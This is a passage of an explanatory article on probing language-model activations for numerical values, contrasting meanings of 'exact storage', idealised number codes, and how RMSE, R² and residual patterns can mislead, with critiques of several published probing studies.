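# What probe error and failed extrapolation show about whether a neural network stores a quantity exactly

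## Activations, probes and the meanings of exact storage

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Researchers have probed language models for grammar, facts and quantities, such as the value of a number in the text. A probe's estimate of a quantity usually has some error. If the text contains "472" and the probe returns 468.9, the network may store only an approximate value. Or it may store 472 exactly, and the probe may have the wrong form or too little training data to recover it. Researchers who fitted different probes to similar language models have disagreed about which explanation is right. To decide, they need to agree on what it means for a network to store a number exactly. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a network can meet one without meeting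 the others.

### From text to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) distinguishes a number, a mathematical object with a magnitude, from a numeral, the string of symbols that represents it. A language model receives only the numeral. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) studies two models that split numerals differently. Llama 3 8B has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, whereas Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so "472" takes three tokens.

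The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called a token embedding, for each vocabulary item. The embeddings for "472" and "473" are unrelated when training begins, so any later similarity between them comes from training.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer also mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. When a numeral spans several tokens, researchers generally use the activation at its last token, because that is the first position where the network has processed all the digits.

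The embedding of "472" is the same vector in every sentence. In later layers, the activation for "472" after "room" differs from the activation after "paid", although the value is the same. This variation from context or wording is called nuisance variation. It limits the resolution of the activations, which is the smallest difference in value that can be distinguished reliably from them across contexts.

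### Fitting a probe and scoring it

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. A trained model f computes an activation f_l(x) at layer l for the input x. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of some property z. The researcher fits g on inputs with known z and scores its performance. Belinkov points out that the score depends on g and the probing dataset as well as on f, which causes most of the difficulties with probing.

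In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained a linear probe to predict numbers from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. They wrote addition questions containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 entries for each length, and saved the activations at every layer and token. They used 80% of the data for fitting, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Because the numbers varied so widely in size, they trained it to predict the base-2 logarithm of the value. They fitted it with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

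A probe's readout form is the family of functions it can be chosen from. A linear form allows only weighted sums, a logarithmic form takes the exponential of a weighted sum, a periodic form reads angles on circles, and a multilayer form is a small neural network.

Testing a probe on unseen data is essential, because a probe with many weights can fit almost anything. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) used a linear probe with 4,096 input coordinates and only 26 different magnitudes to fit. The probe fitted them perfectly at every layer, so Cacioli did not use the fit to choose between layers. The choice of held-out data also matters. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so 1,000 two-digit entries must repeat values, and a test example may be a new sentence containing a number already used in training. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate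 Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) probed token embeddings. Each model has exactly one embedding per integer from 0 to 999, so every held-out example in their 20-fold cross-validation was a value that was not in the probe's training data.

Researchers measure probe error in several ways, and the same probe can look very different depending on the measure. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on four held-out integers.

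| True value | Prediction | Residual (true minus predicted) | Squared residual | Relative error | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.0 | −4.0 | 16.00 | 40% | 14, wrong |
| 200 | 200.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1% | 200, right |
| 500 | 497.0 | 3.0 | 9.00 | 0.6% | 497, wrong |
| 890 | 889.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 890, right |

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared residual. The squared residuals add up to 25.05, their average is about 6.26, and the RMSE is about 2.5, in the same units as the numbers.

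R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. The mean of the four values is 400, and their squared distances from it (152,100, 40,000, 10,000 and 240,100) add up to 442,200. The squared errors add up to 25.05, so R² is 1 − 25.05/442,200, or 0.99994. A probe that always predicted 400 would have an R² of zero.

Relative error is the size of each residual divided by the true value. Here it averages about 10%, nearly all of it due to the miss on 10. The measure suits data that span several scales but is undefined when the true value is 0. Exact-match accuracy is the share of held-out values that the probe gets exactly right, after rounding if they are integers. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. Zhu and colleagues also counted a prediction as approximately right if it fell within 1% of the true number, and by that standard the probe here scores 75%.

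In this example, the probe has a nearly perfect R² but gets half the numbers wrong. These results are consistent because R² measures the errors relative to the spread of the data, while exact match depends on their size relative to the gap between neighbouring integers, which is several hundred times smaller than the spread.

### Three meanings of "stored exactly"

Write h(n, c) for the activation that the network computes when the value is n and the context is c.

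The weakest meaning of exact storage is distinctness, which requires that different values always give different activations, so h(n, c) = h(m, c′) only if n = m. In principle, one could then determine the value from the activation.

Recovery is a more demanding condition. It holds for a stated readout form and a stated tolerance if a single function of that form comes within the tolerance of the true value, for every value in the range and every context. For integers, any tolerance below 0.5 is enough, because rounding then gives the exact value. If the readout can be any function, recovery reduces to distinctness.

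In the strictest sense, a network stores a quantity exactly if a single rule links value and activation over the whole range. Someone who worked out the rule from some of the values could then use it to read the others from their activations. The rule must have far fewer adjustable parameters than there are values, because otherwise a table listing each value's activation would also count.

The embeddings of different numbers can be distinct before any training. If each of the thousand number tokens starts with a random vector, no two vectors are the same, and a deterministic network computes the same embedding from the same token every time. But none of these vectors has anything to do with the size of its number.

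*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformers almost never give two different prompts the same final activations, even though their layers squash, normalise and average. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a function of the network's parameters. With the usual smooth components this function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct a parameter setting that separates the two prompts. A random initialisation therefore gives both prompts the same final activations with probability zero. The paper also proves that gradient descent does not move the parameters into that measure-zero set. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025)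 has a related result for untrained transformers.

The exceptions are contrived, such as two vocabulary items with identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues searched 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tested. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

The theorem covers all prompts, so 472 and 473 get different activations for the same reason that "cat" and "dog" do. Two prompts that contain the same number in different words also get different activations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the differences due to value are large, or that they are similar across contexts. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct in the sense that different prompts have different activations, but it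 leaves open whether any readout of a reasonable form could find the number.

Their method of reading activations illustrates the gap. At each position in the prompt, the algorithm runs the network on different vocabulary items and keeps the one whose activation matches. It recovered every token of 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small. But it needs a complete copy of the network, and it recovers only the numeral, so anyone who wants the value must already know how to read decimal notation.

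How much we learn from recovering a quantity from a network's activations depends on how tightly the readout is restricted. Sutter and colleagues studied maps that align a network's activations with the steps of a hypothetical algorithm. They proved that if the maps may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network aligns with any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect alignment on a language task using randomly initialised language models. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data could extract a number from a network that has learned nothing about quantity.

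One successful readout is enough to show that a quantity can be recovered from the activations, but a failed readout rules out only the particular function that was fitted. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) therefore treats the best probe accuracy at a layer as a lower bound on the accuracy of the representation there.

### Storage and use

A network can store a value exactly, in any of the three meanings, without using it. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the probe's success shows a correlation between the activations and a property that the model may not use to produce its output.

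In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same encoder was trained on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the encoders started with.

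Zhu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2-7B a probe could read the first number of an addition question at every later position in the text. In Mistral-7B, they replaced activations with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. Early in the network, replacing the activations at the digits changed the answer considerably. Replacing them at words and punctuation had almost no effect, except at the last token, which seems to hold the result of the calculation. Because these results come from two different models, they only suggest that most copies of the number go unused. Cacioli reports a starker mismatch between activations and performance. In two models, the activations for durations and distances were spaced in an orderly, roughly logarithmic way, but both models performed at chance when picking the larger of two.

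### Six codes for the integers 0 to 999

A code is the rule that turns a value into an activation vector. In a real network the code is unknown, which makes it hard to judge whether a test of exactness works, so it makes sense to try each test first on codes whose content is known. *Representing Numbers in NLP* (2021), a survey, compares 18 published number encoders and decoders. Cacioli lists the codes that researchers have proposed to describe how language models represent numbers: logarithmic, linear, circular for each digit, and sinusoidal. The six codes below are idealised versions of such schemes, with two deliberately poor ones added. All are free of noise and context.

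The linear code multiplies a fixed vector u by the value, so h(n) = n·u. A linear probe can recover n exactly, and the same rule holds past 999. Most people have this code in mind when they speak of a network representing magnitude. It is not necessarily easy for a network to use. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports that models given a number's value directly as input failed on simple numerical tasks when the range was large.

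The logarithmic code scales the same direction by a logarithm, h(n) = log(n + 1)·u, where adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined at zero. A logarithmic readout recovers every value, but a linear one does not. With natural logarithms and u of length one, the activations for 0 and 1 are 0.69 apart, while those for 998 and 999 are 0.001 apart. In exact arithmetic, any nonzero gap is enough to distinguish and recover the values, but with noise of 0.01 in the activations, a readout could not reliably tell 998 from 999.

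The lookup table assigns an arbitrary vector to each value. A readout that stores all thousand vectors identifies each one without error. A linear probe fitted to all thousand does too, if the vectors have at least 999 coordinates and lie in general position. Neither can decode a vector that it was not given. Kadlčík and colleagues confirmed this by fitting their probes to random vectors and finding zero accuracy on held-out integers. In one special case, each vector has a thousand coordinates, all zero except for a 1 in the position assigned to its value. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) notes that geometric distance in such encodings has no relation to numerical distance. For example, the vector for 3 is as far from the vector for 4 as from the vector for 900.

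The code with one-hot digits does the same thing digit by digit. It has 30 coordinates, split into blocks of ten for the hundreds, tens and units. Each block contains a single 1 that marks the digit. Leading zeros count as digits, so 7 is 007.

Another code uses circles of several periods. For each period T, it contains the pair cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), which is a point that goes round a circle once every T integers. With periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, the number 472 sits at 72°, 259.2° and 169.92°. On the period-10 circle, 472 shares its point with 2 and 12. The period-1,000 circle separates all the values from 0 to 999, but neighbours on it are only 0.36° apart, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle. A periodic readout takes the last digit from the period-10 circle and uses the other two to determine the tens and hundreds digits. The formula still applies past 999, but 1,003 has the same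 code as 3.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes an artificial number encoder of this kind, with periods at every power of ten from 10⁻³ to 10¹², plus terms for the logarithm of the magnitude and for the sign. Levy and Geva looked for a similar code inside language models, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Their tens circle has only ten positions, so 472 sits at 252°, as does every number with 7 as its tens digit. For each digit, their probe maps the activation to a point in the plane and converts the point's angle into a digit, then joins the digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applies a circular probe for the last digit alone to the embeddings of tokens 0 to 999. The probe was right on 84% of test tokens for a model trained on nine-digit addition and on 11%, about chance, for one trained on three-digit addition.

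The last code uses bins 100 wide, with one vector for 0 to 99, another for 100 to 199 and so on. It follows a rule for the hundreds digit, but all the values in a bin share an activation, so distinctness fails. A readout minimizes its worst-case error by giving the middle of the bin, such as 449.5 for 472, and can still be wrong by up to 49.5.

| Code | Distinctness | Recovery to the nearest integer | Single rule for the value |
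|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | Linear readout | Yes, with no upper limit |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Logarithmic readout | Yes, with no upper limit |
| Lookup table | Yes | Only a readout fitted to all 1,000 vectors | No |
| One-hot digits | Yes | Linear readout | Yes, up to 999 |
| Circles (periods 10, 100, 1,000) | Yes | Periodic readout | Yes, up to 999, after which positions repeat |
| Bins 100 wide | No | None | No |

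### Why a linear probe is exact on one-hot digits

As the entry for one-hot digits indicates, a linear probe can read n exactly from this code, even though the code has no coordinate that increases with n. Let a, b and c be the hundreds, tens and units digits, so that n = 100a + 10b + c. Write x₀ to x₉ for the ten coordinates in the hundreds block. Only the coordinate that marks the digit is 1 and the rest are 0, so a = 0·x₀ + 1·x₁ + … + 9·x₉. The digits b and c are weighted sums of their own blocks in the same way, so n is a weighted sum of all 30 coordinates. The coordinate for digit k has weight 100k in the hundreds block, 10k in the tens block and k in the units block. For 472, the three coordinates that equal 1 contribute 400, 70 and 2. A linear probe with these weights has an RMSE of zero, an R² of 1 and an exact-match accuracy of 100%.

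The probe also needs few training examples to become exact. The vector for 472 equals the vector for 400 plus the vector for 70 plus the vector for 2, minus twice the vector for 0, so any linear probe that reads those four numbers correctly must also read 472 correctly. By the same argument, 28 numbers are enough to fix the readout for the whole range from 0 to 999: zero, the nine other single digits, the nine multiples of ten from 10 to 90 and the nine multiples of a hundred from 100 to 900. The probe then reads the remaining 972 exactly without having been trained on them, so testing it on randomly held-out values will not distinguish this code from a magnitude.

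Yet nothing in the code tracks a number's overall size. Every vector has the same length, √3. The distance between two vectors depends only on how many digits differ, so 472 is as far from 473 as from 972, and 499 is farther from 500 than from 999.

The code's projection onto the direction defined by the probe's weights is proportional to n, but this does not make that direction a representation of size, because many other directions give other quantities just as exactly. If the weights of the hundreds and units blocks are swapped, the probe outputs 274 from the vector for 472, and it reverses the digits of every other number without error too. If digit k has weight k in every block, the probe outputs the digit sum, 13. Ten arbitrary weights per block would also give an exact readout, though of a quantity that nobody has ever had a use for. The powers of ten that distinguish the value from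 these other quantities are in the probe's weights, which were fitted to targets that the researcher supplied.

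## What the size of a probe's error shows

A probe with a suitable readout can read most of the idealised codes without error, but probes on real language models nearly always make some errors. Researchers have inferred from large errors that the network stores the quantity imprecisely, and from an R² close to 1 that it stores the quantity accurately, or even exactly. Each inference relies on a premise that is false in general.

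The argument from large errors has two premises:

1. On held-out examples, the probe's typical error is much larger than the gap between neighbouring values.
2. If the activations determined the value precisely, the probe would recover it precisely.

A probe's error can be taken to show that the activations do not determine the value precisely. Kadlčík and colleagues describe earlier research that reasoned this way. Limited success in probing for numbers suggested that embeddings learned from text are inherently unreliable for exact quantities, and that this is why language models make arithmetic mistakes. Kadlčík and colleagues argue instead that the earlier probes had the wrong form for the wave-like patterns in number embeddings. Their own periodic probe recovers the integers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly.

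The argument from a high R² has a similar structure:

1. On held-out examples, the predictions account for nearly all the variance in the true values.
2. If the predictions account for nearly all the variance, the probe recovers nearly every value.

Here too the second premise fails. In the four-number example, R² was 0.99994 and half the predictions rounded to the wrong integer.

### The two parts of the squared error

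Let Z be the true value, H the activation and g(H) the probe's prediction. The best prediction anyone could make from an activation, in terms of squared error, is the average value among all examples with that activation. Call it m(H). The residual then has two parts:

Z − g(H) = [Z − m(H)] + [m(H) − g(H)]

Squaring and averaging gives the two squared parts plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because among examples with the same activation the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. Writing E for an average over examples, we get

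E[(Z − g(H))²] = E[Var(Z | H)] + E[(m(H) − g(H))²]

The first term on the right is the variance that remains in the value once the activation is known. It depends only on the network and the inputs. The second term is the probe's average squared distance from the best possible readout. A researcher who tests a probe measures only the sum. Since neither term can be negative, the sum is an upper limit on the first term, but it sets no lower limit above zero. If the RMSE is 30, the square root of the first term could be anything from 0 to 30. To show that the representation is imprecise, the researcher would need separate evidence that the probe is close to the best readout.

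Two of the six codes show how misleading the sum can be. For the bins 100 wide, which keep only the hundreds digit, the best readout has an RMSE of 28.9 over the integers from 0 to 999, all of it from the first term. The logarithmic code loses nothing, but the best linear probe for it has an RMSE of about 141, all from the second term. Judging by the size of the error, we would wrongly conclude that the bins are about five times as precise as the logarithmic code. The bins also give an R² of 0.99, so the argument from a high R² fails for them too.

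The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, in real transformers, two prompts with different numbers almost never have the same activation. In exact arithmetic, the first term, which is the error of the best possible readout, is therefore almost certainly zero, and all of the error comes from the probe. This is not very useful, because the best possible readout might be extremely complicated.

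We can make the split more useful in two ways. One is to add a little noise to the activations, both when defining the best readout and when testing the probe. The best readout's error then measures what no readout could recover at that noise level, which is close to what resolution means. The other is to consider only readouts of one form, such as linear ones. A linear probe's expected error then splits into the error of the best linear readout and the fitted probe's average squared distance from that readout. Both versions still give only an upper limit on the representation's share of the error.

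Some older published figures are hard to interpret for this reason. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* reports that linear regression on held-out integers between 0 and 999 had an RMSE of 21.5 for ELMo, 23.3 for GloVe, 29.0 for Word2Vec and 64.4 for BERT. Word2Vec's figure is almost the same as the 28.9 that the best readout gets from bins 100 wide, so it is compatible with a representation that contains only the hundreds digit, but it fits an exact representation with a poor readout equally well.

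### From R² to correct integers

The integers from 0 to 9,999 have a standard deviation of about 2,887. A probe with an RMSE of 30 therefore has an R² of 1 − (30/2,887)², or about 0.9999.

A probe's rounded output is correct only if its error is smaller than 0.5. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 30, about 1.3% of the rounded outputs are correct. For 95% to be correct, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.26 (0.5/1.96). R² would then be 0.99999999, but papers don't report R² to that many decimal places.

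The table gives the same calculation for other errors. Its last column is a lower bound on the information in the activations.

| RMSE | R² | Right after rounding (Gaussian errors) | Information about the value, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.989 | 0.13% | 3.0 bits |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 1.3% | 6.3 bits |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 13% | 9.7 bits |
| 1 | 0.9999999 | 38% | 11.2 bits |
| 0.26 | 0.99999999 | 95% | 12.6 bits |

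The probes for the four older models have RMSEs that correspond to R² values between about 0.95 and 0.994, which most people would call good. But if the errors were Gaussian, none of these probes would get more than 2% of the integers right.

The 1.3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are Gaussian. Suppose instead that a probe is exactly right on 99% of values and wrong by 300 on the remaining 1%. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 90,000 = 900, so its RMSE is still 30 and its R² is still 0.9999, but its exact-match accuracy is 99%. Because neither RMSE nor R² can distinguish these two probes, a paper about exactness should also report exact-match accuracy.

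### The information that an error guarantees

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the value. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one integer from 0 to 9,999 takes log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13.3.

A probe's error guarantees a minimum amount of information. Once we know the activation, we know the prediction, so our remaining uncertainty about the value is the same as our uncertainty about the residual. For a given mean square, no distribution is more uncertain than a Gaussian. If N integers are equally likely and the RMSE is e, it follows that

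information ≥ log₂ N − ½ log₂[2πe₀(e² + 1/12)]

where e₀ is 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms, and 1/12 is a correction for values that are whole numbers. With N = 10,000 and e = 30, the bound is 13.3 − 7.0, or 6.3 bits. That is enough to sort the integers into about 80 equal groups.

This bound is again one-sided, and it can be far too low because the formula assumes the worst possible error distribution. The probe that is right 99% of the time has the same RMSE of 30, so the formula gives it 6.3 bits too. But its residual is nearly always zero, and calculating directly from the distribution of the residuals gives at least 13.2 bits.

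### Zhu and colleagues: numbers of two to ten digits

Researchers who probe numbers of very different sizes usually predict the logarithm, which makes R² even harder to interpret. The main example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on 9,000 addition questions, each with two numbers of the same length, from 2 to 10 digits. They trained ridge probes at every layer of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations at its last digit, and that of the model's own answer from the activations at the last token of the question.

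R² was high at every layer, including the first, but fewer than half of the predictions at each layer were within 1% of the true number. The LLaMA-2 probes were most precise in the middle layers. The 13B model was no better than the 7B model, and Mistral-7B was better than both.

The spread of the data explains how these results fit together. For numbers distributed like these, the base-2 logarithm has a standard deviation of about 8.6, so an R² of 0.999 leaves an RMSE of 8.6 × √0.001, or about 0.27. That corresponds to a factor of 2^0.27, or about 1.2, so the probe is typically off by about 20%. If the errors are Gaussian, only 4% of its predictions would be within 1% of the true value. Getting half of them that close would require an R² of about 0.99999.

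Much of that R² can come from the length of the number alone. A readout that used only the number of digits, and returned the average logarithm for that length, would have an R² of 0.99. Both LLaMA-2 and Mistral use one token per digit, and every question begins with the same words, so the position of a number's last digit gives its length. Zhu and colleagues' plots suggest that the probe at the first layer uses little more than the number's length.

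The information bound leads to a similar conclusion. An R² of 0.999 guarantees about 4.4 of the roughly 23 bits needed to specify one of these numbers. The length accounts for 3.2 bits.

The 1% criterion also allows larger errors for longer numbers. A prediction for 47 has to be within 0.47, which is slightly stricter than requiring it to round to 47, but a prediction for 4,700,000,000 can be off by 47 million. Even a probe that always met the criterion would therefore fall far short of showing that the network stores ten-digit numbers exactly.

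In a further test on eight-digit numbers, Zhu and colleagues probed for the part of the number the model had read so far. For 12345678, the target was 12 at the second digit, 123 at the third, and so on. The share of predictions within 1% of the target fell considerably as the sequence got longer, but R² and the mean squared error stayed stable. They conclude that the models are less able to capture the precise value of longer numbers.

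One measure of relative error can fall sharply while another hardly changes. If the RMSE on the log scale rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the errors are Gaussian, the share of predictions within 1% of the true value falls from 85% to 11%, while R² falls only from 0.9999 to 0.986.

Zhu and colleagues leave open two explanations for the low precision. The models may use a stronger, non-linear encoding that a linear probe cannot read properly, or the encoding itself may be imprecise. These are the two terms of the decomposition, and the size of the error doesn't show which is responsible. Their multilayer probes did no better than the linear ones, which is some evidence against the first explanation, but only for the kind of non-linear readout they tried.

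The same paper also contains evidence against the second explanation, at least for short numbers. Mistral-7B answered most four-digit addition questions correctly. It could hardly do this without access to every digit of both numbers, so it must have held both numbers exactly somewhere.

Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B add 5678 and 1234, and replaced some of its activations with those from a run with 9999. Replacing only the layer-8 activation at the 7 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. Replacing only the layer-8 activation at the final 8 gave 6913, as if the number had become 5679. A probe can read the approximate value of the whole number at that final digit, but the calculation seems to use each digit from its own position and make little use of the running total that the probe detects. If so, the error at the last digit could be a real limit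 of that one activation even though the network as a whole has the exact number.

### Twenty decimal places

R² is even less informative about numbers with many decimal places. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested seven embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. The researchers gave the models numbers between 0 and 1 with 1 to 20 decimal places, in datasets of up to 500 samples, and fitted a linear probe to the vectors with five-fold cross-validation.

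R² on these positive decimals was at least 0.95 at every precision. Davies and colleagues infer that the original numbers can be reconstructed well "even at very high precisions". In the short version for the 2026 AAAI conference, they again take these scores to confirm that the embeddings preserve numerical information.

A high R² shows that a readout recovers some of a quantity, but it may recover only the first digit or two. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a readout recovers only the first decimal place. For 0.4729…, it returns 0.45, the middle of the range from 0.4 to 0.5. Its R² is 0.99. With two places R² is 0.9999, and with k places it is 1 − 10^(−2k). All the digits from the third to the twentieth together can change R² by at most 0.0001, which would not show up in a table with two decimal places.

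An R² of 0.95 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.065, so the probe does not reliably determine even the first decimal place. This accuracy guarantees about 1.9 bits of information, while a number with twenty random decimal places contains 66 bits.

For most of the models, R² fell from 1.00 with few decimal places to between 0.95 and 0.97 at worst. Failing to read the later digits cannot explain this fall, since losing everything after the first decimal place would lower R² by only 0.01. The probe must be getting worse at reading the first place as the string gets longer. The extra digits may act as nuisance variation, and Davies and colleagues suggest that rounding the numbers might help in practice. The perfect scores at one decimal place may also overstate the probe's accuracy. There are only eleven such values from 0.0 to 1.0, so any reasonably large sample would have the same numbers in both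 the training and the test data.

Davies and colleagues base their main argument against these embeddings on the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. For a one-dimensional quantity, they expected this component to account for nearly all the variation, but on positive decimals it never accounted for more than 40%, and for some models it accounted for as little as 3%. They call the remaining variation noise.

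This doesn't follow if the question is whether the value is stored exactly. In the code with one-hot digits, the vectors for 0 to 999 vary equally in 27 independent directions, so the first component accounts for 1/27 of the variation, or 3.7%. A linear probe still reads every value from that code without error, because the other directions contain the digits.

R² can also be misleading because of how researchers calculate it. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to sentence embeddings from 13 models to predict a number in the sentence. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on 30% and reported adjusted R², which subtracts a penalty for the number of coordinates the probe uses. Their values run from 1.01 to 4.98, but a share of variance cannot exceed 1.

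The usual formula for adjusted R² is 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of examples and p the number of coordinates. If p is larger than n, the denominator is negative, so the score exceeds 1 and rises with the probe's error. Deng and colleagues do not say how they applied the formula, but their figures are consistent with n = 300, or 30% of their 1,000 samples. The 4.98 for MiniLM-L6, which has 384 coordinates, would then come from an ordinary R² of about −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average. The 1.01 for five models with 4,096 coordinates would come from an R² between 0.81 and 0.94.

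If this reconstruction is right, it reverses one of their conclusions. They were surprised to find that numbers were easier to decode from the older encoder models than from those based on large language models, even though the models based on large language models were better at retrieving sentences with the right number. With the corrected figures, the probe results broadly match the retrieval results.

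### Comparing two close numbers

We can find out how much of the error comes from the probe by looking for finer information about the same numbers elsewhere in the network. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) did this with seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were asked which number is larger in 11,200 pairs, each with one number in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Ridge probes were fitted at each number's last token to predict its base-2 logarithm. The study also used 5,000 numbers from the full text of scientific papers.

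In layer 31 of Mistral-7B, the probe's median relative error was 2.3% on the synthetic prompts and 19.06% on the papers. Yuchi and colleagues think the lower figure was possible only because the probe had overfitted to a very specific prompt format. The upper limit that a probe's error sets on imprecision therefore applies only to contexts like those tested.

They also suggest that numbers play many roles in papers, which the model may represent in different subspaces. In that case, no single linear probe could read them all, and some of the 19% would be the probe's own error.

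The median doesn't show how large the worst errors were. On the papers, R² was only 0.51, so the RMSE was 0.7 times the standard deviation of the data. If the base-2 logarithms of those numbers had a standard deviation of 4, for example, the RMSE would be 2.8, which corresponds to a factor of 7. Half of the predictions were within about 19%, but some of the others must have been wrong by far more.

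Yuchi and colleagues then used the probe's two predictions to decide which number was larger. Across all the models, these comparisons became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of 2. When the base-2 logarithm of their ratio was below 0.2, meaning they were less than about 15% apart, accuracy was no better than chance.

This is hard to reconcile with a median error of 2.3%. If the errors were Gaussian and independent, a probe that precise would correctly order two numbers 7% apart about 93% of the time. The two results come from different variants of the data, one with integers and one with decimals, although Yuchi and colleagues treat the variants as interchangeable. The 2.3% is also for the best layer of a single model. The discrepancy suggests the 2.3% is not a good guide to the resolution of the probes they used for the comparisons.

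They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to make the comparison directly. It used the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both numbers, to predict which was larger. Its overall accuracy was between 93.5% and 98.9%, depending on the model. It too did worse on close pairs, but it generally did better than comparing two predictions, and much better in four of the seven models. Another linear probe on the same activation predicted the logarithm of the ratio. It also did better than comparing two predictions in every model, though its advantage on close pairs was smaller than that of the four best classifiers.

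Part of the advantage is statistical. A probe trained on the comparison itself makes one prediction, so the result contains only one error. When a researcher subtracts one prediction from another, the result contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error of the difference is √2 times as large as either.

The activation at the end of the prompt depends on the two numbers only through the activations at their tokens. If it distinguishes 570 from 580, those earlier activations, taken together, must do so too. The rest of the network and the classifier together act as a readout of those activations, and this readout separates close numbers that the regression probe confuses. At least some of the regression probe's error therefore comes from the probe itself.

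This doesn't show that the network represents either magnitude more finely in any single activation. Yuchi and colleagues presume that the four models with the best classifiers carry out the comparison requested in the prompt. A model could do that by aligning the digits of the two numbers and finding the first place where they differ, without computing a precise magnitude for either. The digits could also come from several tokens, while the regression probe receives only the last token's activation. A classifier that received just the two last-token activations would better test whether each contains the finer information.

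## What patterns in the residuals show

Probes with the same RMSE can make different kinds of errors. The table describes four hypothetical probes tested on the integers from 0 to 9,999, each with an RMSE of 28.9 and an R² of 0.9999.

| What the activations contain | Residuals | Right after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Bins 100 wide | Spread evenly from −49.5 to 49.5 | 1% |
| Linear code with constant noise | Bell curve, equally wide for every value | 1.4% |
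| Logarithmic code with constant noise | Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the value | 4.5% |
| Separate digits, with the hundreds digit off by one in every twelfth number | Exactly 0, 100 or −100 | 92% |

A plot of the residuals would separate all four. If we know the code and the readout, we can predict the pattern. Inferring the code from the pattern is less certain, because the pattern also depends on the probe.

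### Steps and sawteeth

Suppose the activations contain only the number's bin. The best readout returns 449.5 for every true value from 400 to 499, then jumps to 549.5 at 500. Plotted against the true value, the predictions form a staircase. The residual climbs from −49.5 to 49.5 across each bin and then drops back, forming a sawtooth.

Values spread evenly over an interval of width w have a variance of w²/12. A probe that predicts the midpoint of each bin therefore has an RMSE of w/√12, or 28.9 for bins 100 wide. The integers from 0 to 9,999 are spread evenly over a width of 10,000, so R² is 1 − (100/10,000)², or 0.9999. On a plot of predictions against true values over the whole range, the hundred steps look like a straight line. The steps are visible only if the researcher zooms in or plots the residuals.

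A sawtooth can appear even when the activations store the quantity exactly. In the code with one-hot digits, a probe that gives no weight to the tens and units blocks produces the same sawtooth, although the activations contain every digit. A researcher can check for this by training a second probe to predict the first probe's residuals from the same activations. If the activations contain only the bin, no second probe can do better on held-out data than always guessing zero, so one that does better shows that the first probe missed information in the activations. If the second probe also fails, that is weaker evidence that the activations contain only the bin, because the second probe may have the wrong form too.

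### Fans and curves

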